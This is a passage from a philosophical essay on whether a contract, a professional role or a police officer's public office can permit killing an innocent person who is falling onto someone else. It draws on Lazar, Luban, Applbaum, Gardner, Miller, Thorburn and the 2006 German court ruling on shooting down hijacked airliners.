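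A guard and his client can become friends even though he is paid. If they do, the friendship strengthens his duty to protect her, and the contract matters only because it brought them together. He would still have the stronger duty after retiring, whereas an equally well-paid colleague who had never liked her would not have it.

The example of soldiers weakens the case for shooting Threat to save Client. Lazar thinks that comrades-in-arms have special duties to one another because they have shared danger, made sacrifices for each other and worked as a team. Bodyguards who have worked together for years are more like comrades-in-arms than any of them is like a client's friend. Guard would therefore have a better associative reason to shoot Threat to save a colleague from being crushed than to save Client.

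Perhaps Guard can act on somebody else's duty. Lazar imagines a village without a government, where raiders attack with innocent people tied to their horses. The villagers defend their own families, although this endangers the captives. They later appoint the best fighters to guard everyone, and Lazar thinks the reasons that justified families in defending themselves now justify the guards in defending them. He argues that people need their loved ones to be safe but don't necessarily need to protect them personally. A mother who hires a bodyguard for her daughter may therefore transfer her duty to him, and that duty is much weightier than any he could create by signing a contract.

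This works only if the mother herself may kill Threat, and it makes a guard's permission depend on who hired him. A guard hired by a woman's anxious mother might be allowed to shoot, while one hired by a company to protect the same woman might not, unless somebody who loves her adds their authority. Lazar also compares someone who acts on another's behalf to a bailiff authorised by a creditor to take a car. This fails for much the same reason as the householder and plumber comparison, because Threat, unlike the car's owner, has not run up a debt.

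### An invented calculation

The earlier calculation about Client's own permission can be adapted to Guard's duty, again with invented numbers. Here *k* is how many times stronger the contract makes Guard's reason to save Client, and *m* is how many times harder it is to justify killing an innocent person than failing to save one. Suppose *k* is 3 and *m* is 4. A passer-by has no contract, so his *k* is 1.

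| The choice | Passer-by | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Save Client or one drowning stranger | 1 against 1, so either | 3 against 1, so Client |
| Save Client or four drowning strangers | 1 against 4, so the four | 3 against 4, so the four |
| Kill Threat or let Client die | 1 against 4, so don't kill | 3 against 4, so don't kill |
| Kill Threat or let Client and two strangers die | 3 against 4, so don't kill | 5 against 4, so kill |

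As before, a *k* above 1 is enough to justify rescuing a client first, but killing one innocent person for her needs a *k* greater than *m*. The last row shows that a contract too weak to justify the killing by itself could still justify it when saving several people almost does.

We can also use the calculation to test how strong Guard's duty is. If *k* were 5, he could shoot Threat for Client alone, but he would also have to leave four strangers to drown to save her. In general, a duty strong enough to justify killing Threat is also strong enough to justify letting *m* strangers die. On Lazar's figures, the daughter's *k* is about 5.2 and *m* is about 4.8, so his argument narrowly works. Many people would forgive a mother for leaving four or five strangers to drown, and some would think that she ought to. The same choice is much harder to accept from a lifeguard whose only reason is that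 the swimmer he saved had paid.

The arithmetic may mislead in several ways. If McMahan is right about new threats, *m* is higher for shooting someone than for turning a trolley, so a low *m* taken from the trolley case is too generous to Guard. He also mentions Kamm's idea that a consideration may count differently once one of the options is killing, in which case a *k* based on cases of drowning people may be of little use in the well case. And he thinks the values may not be precise enough to compare in this way. Someone who believes that only a catastrophe could outweigh Threat's right to life would say that no ordinary contract could give Guard a high enough *k*.

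### The third person's complaint

If a contract does raise *k*, it weakens Threat's protection without his agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* notes that special duties puzzle outsiders, who may ask why other people get more just because of how they are related. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection. He imagines three people, A, B and C, who owe each other only general duties until A and B join a group whose members have special duties to one another. A and B must now put each other's interests before C's in many situations, while C's duties to them stay the same. They therefore gain stronger claims to help on top of the rewards of belonging. The objection is stronger if they were already richer than C.

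Scheffler contrasts the distributive objection with a complaint made on behalf of the people who have the duties, that nobody should acquire such a duty without choosing it. Guard has no such complaint, because he signed a contract. But Scheffler points out that the distributive objection applies to contractual duties too, since an agreement between A and B doesn't explain why C should be worse off because of it.

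Suppose Client and Threat are walking above the well on a windy day. Client is rich and pays Guard to come with her. Threat wants a guard but can't afford one. If the wind blows Threat onto Client and her contract gives Guard a high enough *k*, Guard may kill Threat. If it blows Client onto Threat instead, nobody at the rim has a special duty to save Threat. The two are equally innocent and run the same risk, but only Client's survival could justify a killing. Giving Threat a guard would make things more equal, but it would bring back the problem of opposing guards.

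Scheffler thinks that the objection rests on the equal value of persons, but that special duties also have real authority for most people, and that the two conflict within ordinary morality. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (2006), Abizadeh and Gilabert write that he later argued we must balance the two, but they question whether the tension is genuine.

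In his 2009 article, Lazar replies that the objection wrongly treats duties as a resource to share out fairly. A's duty not to kill B comes from the importance of B's life and doesn't depend on everyone having an equal share of duties. Lazar adds that C has a complaint only if he loses something he is entitled to. C was never entitled to generosity, so he has no complaint if A and B become less generous to him. He also has no special complaint if A has the same duty to save B and C, can save only one of them, and saves B.

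This is a good answer for the drowning stranger whom a lifeguard saves second, but it supports Threat's case rather than Guard's. Threat is asking Guard not to kill him, rather than asking for generosity or priority in a rescue. He was entitled not to be killed before Client signed anything. Lazar could say that this entitlement gives way if the duty to Client is weightier. But the objector doubts that a contract can make it weightier, and Lazar defends that kind of weight only for close relationships.

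The two cases also differ in what would have happened without the contract. If the client had not hired the lifeguard, the stranger might have had no lifeguard at all, so it is hard for him to say that the contract made him worse off. Without Guard at the rim, Threat would have landed on Client and survived, so a contract between two other people would lead to his death. People can therefore accept hired rescuers who put their clients first, as Frowe does, while denying that being hired can make it permissible to kill an innocent person.

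### Whether payment matters

None of this shows that protecting people for money is wrong. *In Defence of Mercenarism* (Fabre 2010) defends people who fight for money. Fabre defines a mercenary as someone who sells military skills to one side in a war without going through a state's own recruitment and training. She compares a soldier who enlists in his country's army with one who joins a private company and one who works freelance. All three expect to kill and are paid, so if the value of choosing one's own occupation allows the enlisted soldier to do this, it is hard to see why it does not allow the others.

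Fabre thinks this argument is incomplete because a contract needs two parties, and a state that hires mercenaries isn't choosing an occupation. She mainly argues that justified defence is important enough that people may be paid to provide it, just as farmers may sell food that will go to starving people and doctors may charge for saving lives. One of her examples is a private soldier who guards a senior official and may kill if necessary. For the defence to be justified, she requires that the war be just and that the soldiers avoid unnecessary and disproportionate harm and respect the immunity of civilians. She says that current practice does not meet these conditions.

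If Fabre is right, payment doesn't make a permissible killing wrong. But her argument doesn't support the idea that payment makes a wrongful killing permissible. A doctor may charge for an operation she may do for free, but no fee would allow her to take Threat's organs. So Guard's wages don't affect whether he may shoot Threat.

Cordelli criticises mercenary contracts without assuming that fighting for profit is wrong. She thinks that a mercenary who promises to keep fighting even when he is almost certain to die is trying to give away his right to decide whether to sacrifice his life, which no private contract can transfer. If he keeps that right, she argues, the state should generally not accept his offer. A mercenary may use force for a state only because he must do so to keep his promise, so if the promise is invalid, he has no permission to fight. Her argument concerns combat for states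 that could maintain their own armies, and it would cover a bodyguard only if his contract forbade him to leave when he was likely to die. But it is another reason not to base a permission to kill on a contract, since any defect in the contract would remove the permission.

Cordelli also describes the objections of James Pattison, a critic of private military force, who argues that privatising war distributes security unjustly and lets governments and companies escape democratic control. An Oxford University Press (2014) post about claims of mercenaries in Ukraine recommends similar wariness towards private military and security companies, even though they say they are different from mercenaries. In a comment on the post, one reader asked whether the Gurkhas, recruits from Nepal, morally taint the British Army. That is a fair challenge to anyone who objects to foreigners fighting for pay,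 but it doesn't answer Pattison, because the Gurkhas serve under a government that voters can remove.

Pattison's worry about distribution applies to bodyguards even when they never shoot anyone, because richer people can buy more safety. The worry is much more serious if the contract also changes whom the guard may kill. If Client pays double for a premium service, she can reasonably expect a better-trained guard or a second one. But it would be absurd for *k* to rise with the price, so that Guard would be allowed to kill Threat for a premium client but not for a standard one. A defender of contractual weight can say that *k* depends on the promise rather than the price. A volunteer who promises to protect Client for free would then have the same *k* as Guard.

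## Does a professional role permit what would otherwise be wrong?

Guard has a profession as well as a contract, and people often do things at work that would be wrong anywhere else. Surgeons cut strangers open, bailiffs take other people's furniture, and judges send people to prison. Asked to justify this, they would likely cite their profession. If a profession can change what a person may do, as role morality holds, Guard may not need any permission from Client. Perhaps he may shoot Threat as a bodyguard, even if no private person may.

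### The lawyer and the builder

Most of the debate has been about lawyers. Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill. The homeowner admits to her lawyer that she owes the money, but the builder filed his claim a week too late, so the lawyer gets the court to dismiss it. A friend who helped her cheat the builder would have behaved badly, but many lawyers would say that her lawyer only did his job.

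In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the American philosopher David Luban argues against what he calls the "standard conception" of the lawyer's role. Its principle of partisanship requires a lawyer to do everything the law allows to help his client win, and its principle of nonaccountability frees him from moral responsibility for doing so. Luban thinks full partisanship is justified when a lawyer defends someone accused of a crime, because the state is so much stronger than the defendant. It may also be justified when a poor or vulnerable client faces a powerful institution. For ordinary civil disputes, he finds only the pragmatic defence that a society like ours has no better way to settle them. A lawyer in such a dispute therefore can't excuse his conduct just by pointing to the legal system.

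Luban does think that a role can sometimes justify an act that ordinary morality condemns. The justification has four steps:

1. The institution is morally good.
2. The institution's structure requires the role.
3. Certain duties are essential to the role.
4. Those duties require the act.

Luban gives the example of a logistics officer for a charity that takes food to people in famines. She needs trucks from a local boss, and she overhears him sending someone to murder a man that night. The boss tells her that if anyone warns the man and he escapes, she will get no trucks. She can defend keeping quiet by saying that her job is to find transport, that the charity can't work without it, and that the food will save many lives. Luban contrasts her with a team of anthropologists in the same village who must also keep quiet to carry on their work. Their research has value, but not enough to justify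 letting a man die. So it isn't enough to justify an act by the role and the role by the institution, because the good the institution does must also outweigh the harm of the act.

### Taking the bodyguard through the four steps

Private protection is a good institution, though not as clearly good as famine relief. Bodyguards protect witnesses from gangs, women from violent former husbands, and film stars from their fans. Luban's reason for favouring criminal defence suggests that the case for bodyguards is strongest when the client is weaker than whoever threatens her, and weakest when she is merely rich. The role is clearly necessary, since a protection service has to employ people to do the protecting.

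It is harder to show that the role must include a duty to kill people whom the guard knows to be innocent. Bodyguards have to plan routes, watch crowds and get between the client and an attacker. A firm could forbid its guards to kill innocent people and still do nearly all its work, because its clients are mostly afraid of murderers and kidnappers. Guards seldom have time to find out whether an attacker is drugged or malicious, but that doesn't support a duty to shoot when, as with Guard, they already know.

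Suppose that Guard's firm imposes the duty anyway, and so requires him to shoot Threat because nothing else will save Client. He must still compare the good with the harm. He would be killing one person himself to save one other, whereas the logistics officer could weigh many lives against one and had only to stay silent. He might argue that clients will stop trusting bodyguards if bodyguards hold their fire.

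David Wasserman (1990) rejects a similar argument about lawyers in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing*. He discusses the Lake Pleasant case, in which a man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two other victims, teenagers still listed as missing. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families went on hoping. Luban defends their silence on the ground that confidentiality protects defendants from an overreaching state. Wasserman replies that defendants need a general practice of confidentiality, which one discreet tip-off would hardly have damaged. Legislators may be right to impose a duty without exceptions, since lawyers would make too many exceptions if allowed to. But a lawyer who knows this must still decide whether to tell the two families.

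Wasserman thinks the Lake Pleasant lawyers would have a better defence if they had promised secrecy to get their client to talk. They would then be bound by an ordinary promise, whether or not the adversary system is justified. Guard can't use this defence, because a promise to protect Client doesn't cover wrongful ways of protecting her. He also can't argue that refusing would harm his profession, since few people would dismiss their bodyguards because one guard had refused to kill an innocent man falling down a well.

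### Who takes Threat's side?

The homeowner's lawyer can at least say that the builder may have a lawyer too, and that a judge who works for neither side will decide the case. The homeowner's lawyer doesn't have to be fair to the builder, because other people in the courtroom have that job. If the judge gets it wrong, the builder may be able to appeal.

Nobody at the well has the job of being fair to Threat. Even if he had a guard of his own, there would be no judge. A court might try Guard afterwards, and the prospect of a trial might make him more careful. But Threat would already be dead by then, whereas the builder gets a hearing before he loses his money. Legislators and licensing bodies can consider people like Threat when they write rules on the use of force, but they can't see the particular situation Guard faces.

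Guard is therefore the only person who can consider Threat's claim in time. If he is as partisan as the lawyer, nobody will consider it. A well-designed role for bodyguards would have to include some of the judge's work, which means giving weight to the interests of the person they are about to shoot.

### The executioner of Paris

The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is more sceptical than Luban about what roles can permit. He imagines a country called Badland, where people lie and cheat for their own advantage whenever they can get away with it. In neighbouring Roland, everyone has a trustee to look after his interests and serves as a trustee for someone else. The trustees lie and cheat just as much, and the same people suffer, but people in Roland are proud of their virtue because each is only doing his duty to a client. Applbaum asks how a professional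 can have a duty to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for himself.

Applbaum's most extreme example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. Sanson kept his post through the French Revolution, beheaded the king, and went on to execute many of the politicians who had given him his orders. In *Professional Detachment*, an essay first published in 1995, Applbaum imagines a debate between Sanson and a critic, Mercier. *Session 26*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the essay, sets out the main exchanges.

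Mercier accuses Sanson, an executioner, of killing for pay. Sanson replies that soldiers and doctors are paid too, and that he lets the courts decide who should die. He thinks it is incoherent to approve of capital punishment and condemn the man who carries it out. Mercier answers that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. He also points out that Sanson will kill for any government and has killed innocent people.

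Sanson accepts that he executes innocent people, provided an authorised court has condemned them. If he spared the prisoners he thought innocent, he would be killing the others on his own judgement, which would make him an assassin. He must ask whether an executioner's life is worth choosing, but once he has chosen it, he can't ask the same question about each execution. He thinks it is worth choosing because the state's executions keep private citizens from taking revenge themselves. He would resign if the state became so unstable that his work no longer prevented this.

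Even if Sanson's argument succeeds, Guard can't use it, because no court has condemned Threat. Kamm's idea that an agent's responsibility can pass to his principal doesn't solve this problem, because Client is one of the two people whose lives are at stake and can hardly judge between them.

Sanson replaces a verdict with his own opinion when he spares a prisoner, but Guard overrides no verdict if he shoots murderers and not innocent people, and he doesn't become an assassin. He may shoot a murderer because of what the murderer is doing, and that reason is missing when an innocent man falls. Guard also can't say that he is saving Paris from private killing, since his shot would be a private killing.

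### "Neutralising a threat"

A guard might describe what he did in professional terms, reporting to his firm that he neutralised a threat. Applbaum considers the argument that professions create new kinds of act, which can be judged only by the profession's own rules. Castling is an act of this kind. Nobody can castle except in a game of chess, so it makes no sense to ask whether castling would be wrong if chess didn't exist. If protecting a client were like castling, it would make no sense to ask whether a role permits what would otherwise be wrong, because nobody could perform the act outside the role.

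Applbaum argues that the ordinary description of an act stays true when a professional adds another description. A company may call its conduct the nonperformance of a contract, but it has still broken a promise. A lawyer who tries to make a jury believe something he knows to be false may call this zealous advocacy, but Applbaum thinks he is lying. When lawyers protested that he had misdescribed their work, Applbaum replied that the misdescription lay in the practice of lawyering. His Sanson claims that any vengeful citizen could have killed Robespierre, but that only an executioner could execute him. That may be so, but either act would kill Robespierre, and an innocent man in his place could complain of being killed.

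"Neutralising a threat" and "killing a man who has done nothing" are both true descriptions of what Guard does, but the second is the one that matters to Threat. "Neutralising a threat" also leaves out how Guard did it. Catching Threat in a net would neutralise the threat too, and Threat would have no complaint.

Some professional terms do mark a moral difference. A surgeon's incision differs morally from a stabbing because the patient has agreed to it and it is meant to do her good. Those facts make the cut permissible, and we can state them without mentioning surgery. The fact behind "neutralising a threat" is that Threat will crush Client unless somebody stops him. That fact already made the case difficult, and a hiker at the rim could cite it as readily as Guard.

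Applbaum thinks a role can justify harming someone if that person could reasonably accept the justification. He thinks the most promising justification is fair play. People who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens, so perhaps they can't complain when others use tactics that the scheme allows.

An appeal to fairness might cover some cases of opposing guards. Suppose Client and Threat both hire guards who they know will shoot anyone about to crush their employer. Threat has willingly benefited from this protection, so it might be unfair of him to object when Client's guard does what Threat wanted his own guard to do. But if Threat has no guard, or hired one only to deter kidnappers, he has not joined such a scheme.

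Everyone else seems to have little reason to accept the scheme. If people chose a rule before knowing whether they would be falling or at the bottom of the well, letting guards shoot wouldn't improve their chances of survival, because one person lives and one dies under either rule. If only some of them could afford guards, the rule would shift deaths from those who could to those who couldn't.

### The case for keeping to the role

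Defenders of roles can reply that Wasserman and Applbaum are wrong to judge acts within a practice one at a time. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act that falls under it. The legal ethicist Bradley Wendel uses the example of promising. Promises are valuable because they let people rely on one another, and this works only if people who make promises stop asking whether keeping each one will do the most good. Someone who breaks a promise whenever breaking it would be slightly better has not understood what promising is. In the same way, a client can't rely on a bodyguard who keeps reconsidering whether her life is worth protecting.

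Wendel's argument about lawyers also depends on moral disagreement. Simon (2015) groups him with Tim Dare and Daniel Markovits, who also start from people's conflicting values, and reports that they put social order before justice. If lawyers acted on their own ideas of justice, the builder's chances would depend on the opinions of whichever lawyer the homeowner hired. *Pluralism, Polarization, and the Common Good* defends a list of the legal profession's basic values that includes the rule of law but leaves out justice.

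This is the best defence of professional roles, and part of it applies to bodyguards. Philosophers have disagreed about innocent threats for decades, and Client could reasonably be angry if Guard let her die because he found McMahan persuasive, when another guard would have agreed with Thomson and protected her.

But according to the reply, professionals should defer to the law, not to their clients, and it is probably illegal for Guard to shoot Threat. So if Guard put his own moral opinions aside and kept strictly to a lawful role, he would not shoot Threat at the well.

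The comparison with promising is also limited. A promise can rule out reconsidering because of inconvenience, and perhaps because breaking it would do more good, but it doesn't rule out considering the rights of people who aren't party to it. That is why the assassin's promise gave him no reason to kill. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, describes moral theory as usually starting from what people owe one another simply as persons, apart from any relationship between them. A defender of roles can fairly say that this leaves out much of what parents, nurses and bodyguards owe, but it explains very well the duty not to kill Threat, which Guard had before he took the job.

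### Citizens in uniform

In *Criminals in Uniform* (2012), the legal philosopher John Gardner asks what difference it makes that a killer is a police officer. He begins with the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, who praised English law for holding officials responsible in the ordinary courts like anyone else. Police officers have some extra legal permissions, for example to enter land and seize goods, but an officer who relies on one has to plead it as a defence, just as a bailiff does. The legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn takes the opposite view, that a citizen who lawfully defends somebody is temporarily acting as a public official. He objects that Dicey's doctrine makes a police officer little more than a paid citizen.

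Gardner replies that police officers can be subject to different moral demands without there being a separate morality for officials. Everyone has a duty not to kill. Police officers also have a duty to protect people from being killed, which comes with the job even if their contracts don't mention it. An officer who kills someone therefore does the opposite of what he is there to do. Gardner compares this to being killed by one's mother or husband. Other things being equal, an officer needs a stronger justification than a civilian would for the same killing.

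Gardner adds that the police are supposed to be the last line of protection. Someone threatened by a neighbour or a private guard can, at least in principle, turn to the police. De Menezes had nobody to turn to, because the police as an institution were acting against him.

Gardner thinks a justified act can still breach a duty. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an officer at Auschwitz tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, or he will kill both. Gardner thinks she is justified in giving up one child but still fails in her duty to protect that child. A police officer who kills a hostage to stop a massacre may be in a similar position.

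Gardner allows an exception for people who are morally implicated in the threat. If de Menezes had really been about to detonate a bomb, an officer's duty to protect him would have lapsed as far as was necessary to stop him. Threat is not morally implicated, so an officer who shot him would breach the duty to protect him as well as the duty not to kill, even if the officer had some justification.

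Unlike a police officer, Guard has no duty to protect Threat, so in this one respect it is less bad for him to shoot Threat than for an officer to do so. But suppose a company has hired Guard to protect two of its directors, and the wind blows one of them down the well towards the other. Guard then has the same professional duty to both. His role gives him no reason to prefer the director at the bottom, and it strengthens the objection to killing the falling director, whom he was also hired to keep alive.

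### What a role can still do

Gardner compares becoming a police officer to becoming a plumber or a foster parent. New tasks bring new duties, and sometimes new permissions that people need to do those tasks well. Perhaps a bodyguard may stare at strangers or stand in their way when it would be rude for anyone else to do so, since the strangers lose very little.

A role can also turn an option into a duty. Suppose a murderer is aiming at Client. A hiker with a rifle may shoot the murderer, but many people would accept his refusing because he couldn't live with having killed someone. Guard can't refuse for that reason, because he took a job that includes such killings. If Thomson is right, he can't refuse to shoot Threat for that reason either, but if McMahan is right, shooting Threat at the well isn't permitted, so the role can't make it a duty.

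Guard's duties also begin long before anyone falls. He should have found out about the well, steered Client away from it on a windy day, and brought equipment for accidents as well as attacks. A hiker does nothing wrong by not carrying a net, but if Guard left his in the car, he is partly at fault if killing Threat is the only way to save Client by the time Threat is falling.

A role can also make a mistake harder to excuse. Gardner thinks English law is wrong to acquit anyone who kills because of an honest but unreasonable belief, and especially wrong to acquit police officers, whose job requires them not to jump to conclusions. He notes that courts could also expect more from people in private professional roles. Suppose Threat was going to land on a ledge, well clear of Client, and a careful look would have shown this. A panicking hiker who shot him might have a fair excuse, but Guard's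 excuse would be much weaker because judging such dangers is Guard's job.

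## Do police have a permission that private guards lack?

Threat could complain that Client's contract was an agreement between two other people, but he can't say the same about the police, who act for everyone in their jurisdiction, including him. If anyone at the rim of the well has the standing to choose between two innocent people, a public official seems a better candidate than a guard paid by Client. The law already gives officers some powers that guards lack, mostly over arrest, but that doesn't settle whether an officer may kill an innocent threat whom Guard would have to spare.

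### The armed bank robber

Seumas Miller (2016), in *Shooting to Kill*, argues that police have a moral permission of their own. He starts from a theory of self-defence. An attacker suspends his right not to be killed by you if he is a deadly threat to you, intends to kill you, is responsible for that intention, and neither has a decisive justification nor reasonably believes he has one. He suspends the right only against you, so a passer-by who shoots him to save you may be overriding a right that he still holds against the passer-by.

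Threat is a deadly threat to Client, but he does not intend to kill her. The drugged driver may intend to kill her, but the villain is responsible for that. On this theory, both men keep their right to life, even against Client.

Miller thinks that police officers have the same right of self-defence as everyone else but a stricter duty to defend other people. Citizens owe one another protection, and in modern states they divide this work by setting up a police force. An officer must therefore take risks that a passer-by need not. This stricter duty does not let an officer kill anyone whom a passer-by may not. In Miller's view, officers' extra permission to kill comes from their duty to uphold the law.

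Suppose a man has robbed a bank of millions and is hiding with a gun. He will shoot to avoid capture, but if the police leave him alone he will hurt nobody. If officers go in and end up killing him, they can't justify it purely as self-defence, because they could have driven away. But if the police always drove away, anyone willing to shoot could escape arrest. Miller concludes that police may kill the robber as a last resort to enforce the law. A private citizen in the same position should normally retreat.

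This looks like killing a man over money. Miller replies that the police would much prefer the robber to surrender, and that by deliberately ruling this out he has forced the choice on them and is partly responsible for his own death. Miller admits that the permission is risky, because an individual officer has to decide, before any trial, that the man is guilty and will shoot, and because it is hard to say which crimes are serious enough. He also thinks that in a declared emergency police might be allowed to shoot escaping looters whom they have warned, which no private guard could do on his own authority.

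If Miller is right, police do have a permission that Guard lacks, but it depends on what the other person has done and could stop doing. At the well, the wind forced the choice, and Threat can't surrender. The driver can't surrender either, because the drug has taken away his control. Miller's permission to defend others applies against people who are trying to kill, which fits the driver's behaviour but not Threat's. However, the underlying theory gives no reason to think that even the driver has lost any right.

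### Deciding and doing

Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, asks who has the authority to decide that a normally criminal act is justified. An officer who searches a house without a warrant usually has no justification, even if a magistrate would have granted one on request. The search would be just as useful with or without the warrant, so its usefulness can't be the whole justification. Thorburn infers that a justification involves a power in Hohfeld's sense, which is an ability to change what people may do. Magistrates exercise such a power when they issue warrants, parents when they discipline a child, and a ship's captain when he has the crew throw cargo overboard in a storm. Thorburn thinks a court should later ask whether the person who made the decision had the authority to make it and did so reasonably, not what the judge would have done.

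Private people who use force in defence also make such decisions. Thorburn thinks they do so as temporary officials, at the bottom of the state's hierarchy, and only when no real official is available. He remarks that many of them, perhaps most, are private security staff. Gardner's reply, *Justification under Authority*, denies both that justifications are powers and that citizens who use them are acting as officials.

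On Thorburn's account, an officer standing beside Guard should decide whether anybody shoots. But officials must use their powers for the purposes the law recognises. Thorburn cites Blackstone, who thought that killing was justified only for the state's own purposes, such as carrying out a death sentence, overcoming resistance to arrest or preventing a serious crime. The driver's attack at least resembles a crime that an officer could prevent, but nobody is committing a crime when the wind blows Threat into the well.

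A legal justification may also cover acts that are morally wrong. Thorburn takes an example from the legal theorist Mitchell Berman, in which a householder uses force against an old, deranged and disabled intruder although he could easily have left by the back door. His use of force may be legally justified, but a decent person would have left.

Suppose a senior officer at the rim orders a junior one to shoot Threat. On Thorburn's account, a valid decision by the senior officer can justify what the junior does. Miller thinks that a soldier who receives a lawful order gives up the choice of whether to use lethal force, but a police officer does not. Miller's view is more plausible at the well, because the order gives the junior officer no new information about Threat, who is falling in plain sight.

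The legal philosopher Alon Harel ties some acts more closely to public office. He argues that deciding on an act can't always be separated from carrying it out, so when a judge sentences a man to prison, it can matter who locks the door. In an article on why only the state may punish, which Thorburn discusses, Harel argues that the state should impose the punishments it decides on, just as a parent who decides on a child's punishment should also impose it. The thought is that a private person who punishes a fellow citizen imposes his own judgement on an equal, whereas an official can act in the name of everyone, including the offender.

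Defensive killing doesn't seem to belong to the state as punishment does. If it did, an officer might be allowed to kill an innocent threat when Guard would not be. But nobody thinks a hiker must wait for an officer while a man stabs a child. Harel's argument also implies only that private people lack certain permissions, not that officials may do wrong. Only the state may punish, but it may not punish people who have done nothing. To apply the argument to the well case, we would first have to show that somebody may kill Threat.

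### Whether a badge matters

The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that public office has this kind of moral importance. His *When May We Kill Government Agents?* compares pairs of cases. In the first case of one pair, a masked man starts shooting at children in a park, and a bystander, Ann, kills him before he kills any of them. In the second, a police officer stops a minivan driven by an unarmed woman with three children in the back and immediately starts firing at the windows, and Ann shoots him. Many people are sure that Ann may kill the masked man but hesitate about the officer. Brennan thinks she may kill both. His "moral parity thesis" is that any conditions that permit killing a civilian in defence also permit killing a democratic official on duty.

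He finds the opposite view puzzling because it implies that Ann's neighbours could take away her right to defend people by giving someone an office. His thesis concerns what people may do to officials, not what officials may do, so someone could accept it and still think that officers may shoot people whom civilians must spare. But his point about neighbours can be extended. If voters can't remove Ann's right to defend the children by giving the gunman a badge, it is hard to see how they could remove Threat's right to life by giving a badge to someone at the rim.

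A defender of public authority can answer that holding public office does change which acts are wrong. In another of Brennan's examples, a health guru who disapproves of caffeine sends henchmen to capture coffee drinkers and lock them in his basement. Ann may resist a henchman, but she normally shouldn't resist an officer with a warrant for a real crime, even though he also wants to lock her up. In the official version of the case, Brennan uses a marijuana raid with a ten-year sentence, and much of his argument for resisting comes from the injustice of the law.

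Arrest shows what public authority can contribute. People disagree about who committed a crime, and a system of warrants, lawyers and trials settles this more fairly than the guru could. The arrested person will get a hearing, and the police can release her if they have made a mistake. But when an officer shoots Threat, there is no hearing, and a mistake can't be undone. The officer makes the same decision Guard would have made, with the same information and in the same half second.

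### Two people to protect

The officer's advantage over Guard was that the officer acts for everyone, but everyone includes Threat. Thorburn compares a public official's duties with those of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must use power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. A trustee may not sell one beneficiary's house to pay another's debts. Thorburn suggests that officials owe a similar duty to the public, so the officer can't treat Threat, a member of the public who has had an accident, simply as a danger to it.

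Fiduciaries must treat beneficiaries of the same class equally. Thorburn cites *United States v. Holmes* (1842), about a sailor who helped throw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The court thought that when one person must die to save others, drawing lots is the fairest way to choose. Perhaps the officer should toss a coin, if there were time.

If Client and Threat were both drowning and the officer had one lifebelt, a coin toss would be fair, because each would have the same claim to it. At the well, Client needs the officer to rescue her, while Threat needs only that the officer not kill him. A coin toss would give Threat an even chance of being killed so that Client could have an even chance of being rescued. That treats them alike only if a claim to be rescued is as strong as a claim not to be killed, and most people who distinguish killing from letting die will say it isn't.

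Thomson would object that Client has not only a claim to rescue but also a right that Threat not kill her. If so, the officer may shoot, as Guard and the hiker may, and public office only turns that permission into a duty. If McMahan is right, none of them may shoot. On the prerogative view, Client and Threat could each ask the officer to use their permission on their behalf. Guard could accept Client's request and ignore Threat's, but the officer serves both of them, and nobody can give each of two lives extra weight over the other.

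Miller doesn't think citizens can transfer a right to kill in self-defence, although he allows that someone can delegate the exercise of a right while keeping it. The police therefore can't have gained a wider permission by collecting everybody's rights of self-defence. Even if they could, Threat's right would be among those collected.

The state owes both Client and Threat protection, and officials can wrong either of them by neglect. An officer can fully respect Threat's claim by not shooting, but can meet Client's claim to rescue only by killing Threat. So it seems wrong to say that an officer who holds fire is failing Client just to avoid killing someone. The officer should use a net or a rope if there is one, and the council should have covered the well. Miller says that police use of lethal force should not put innocent third parties at risk, partly because protecting citizens is a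 main purpose of the job. If an officer may not risk hitting a bystander to stop a murderer, the officer needs a very good explanation for aiming at Threat.

### The hijacked airliner

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) deals with a similar conflict between two groups of people whom the state must protect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man in a small plane threatened Frankfurt in 2003, the German parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if somebody was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would prevent it. Six people who flew often filed a complaint, saying that the law allowed the state to kill them if they were victims of a hijacking.

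The court struck down the provision for two reasons. Germany's constitution does not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief, and killing the crew and passengers would violate their right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity. They can't escape or influence what is happening, and the state would decide unilaterally that they must die to save others. In the court's view, that treats them as mere objects of a rescue operation.

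The court rejected the replies from the law's supporters. Some said that passengers accept the risk when they board, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers were about to die anyway. The court answered that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that nobody on the ground could be sure that the passengers were beyond rescue. Pilots told the judges that an interceptor's crew would see little of what was happening inside the plane, and that any view about the hijackers' aims would stay speculative until the end.

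In the conjoined twins' case, the court allowed the surgery that would kill Mary, partly because she would soon die whatever the surgeons did. The German judges would not have accepted that reason. Threat has a stronger claim not to be killed than either Mary or the passengers, because he will live for years if nobody shoots him.

The supporters' argument closest to the well case was that people trapped in a plane become part of the weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court said that this denies their humanity by treating them as part of a thing. It's hard to see why Threat should lose his protection because his own body is the weapon that will crush Client, while the passengers are only inside one. He has no more influence over his fall than they have over the plane.

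Nor can the difference be that the state would be using the passengers and only removing Threat, because the state doesn't need the passengers to be on board. If shooting them down treats them as objects, it must be because the state disposes of their lives without regard to anything they have done, and that applies to Threat as well.

The court did allow the state to shoot down a plane with only hijackers aboard. It reasoned that holding people accountable for their "self-determined conduct" respects them as persons, and that hijackers can save themselves at any time by abandoning their plan. Neither reason applies to the falling man, so if the judges' reasoning is sound, he should be treated like the passengers.

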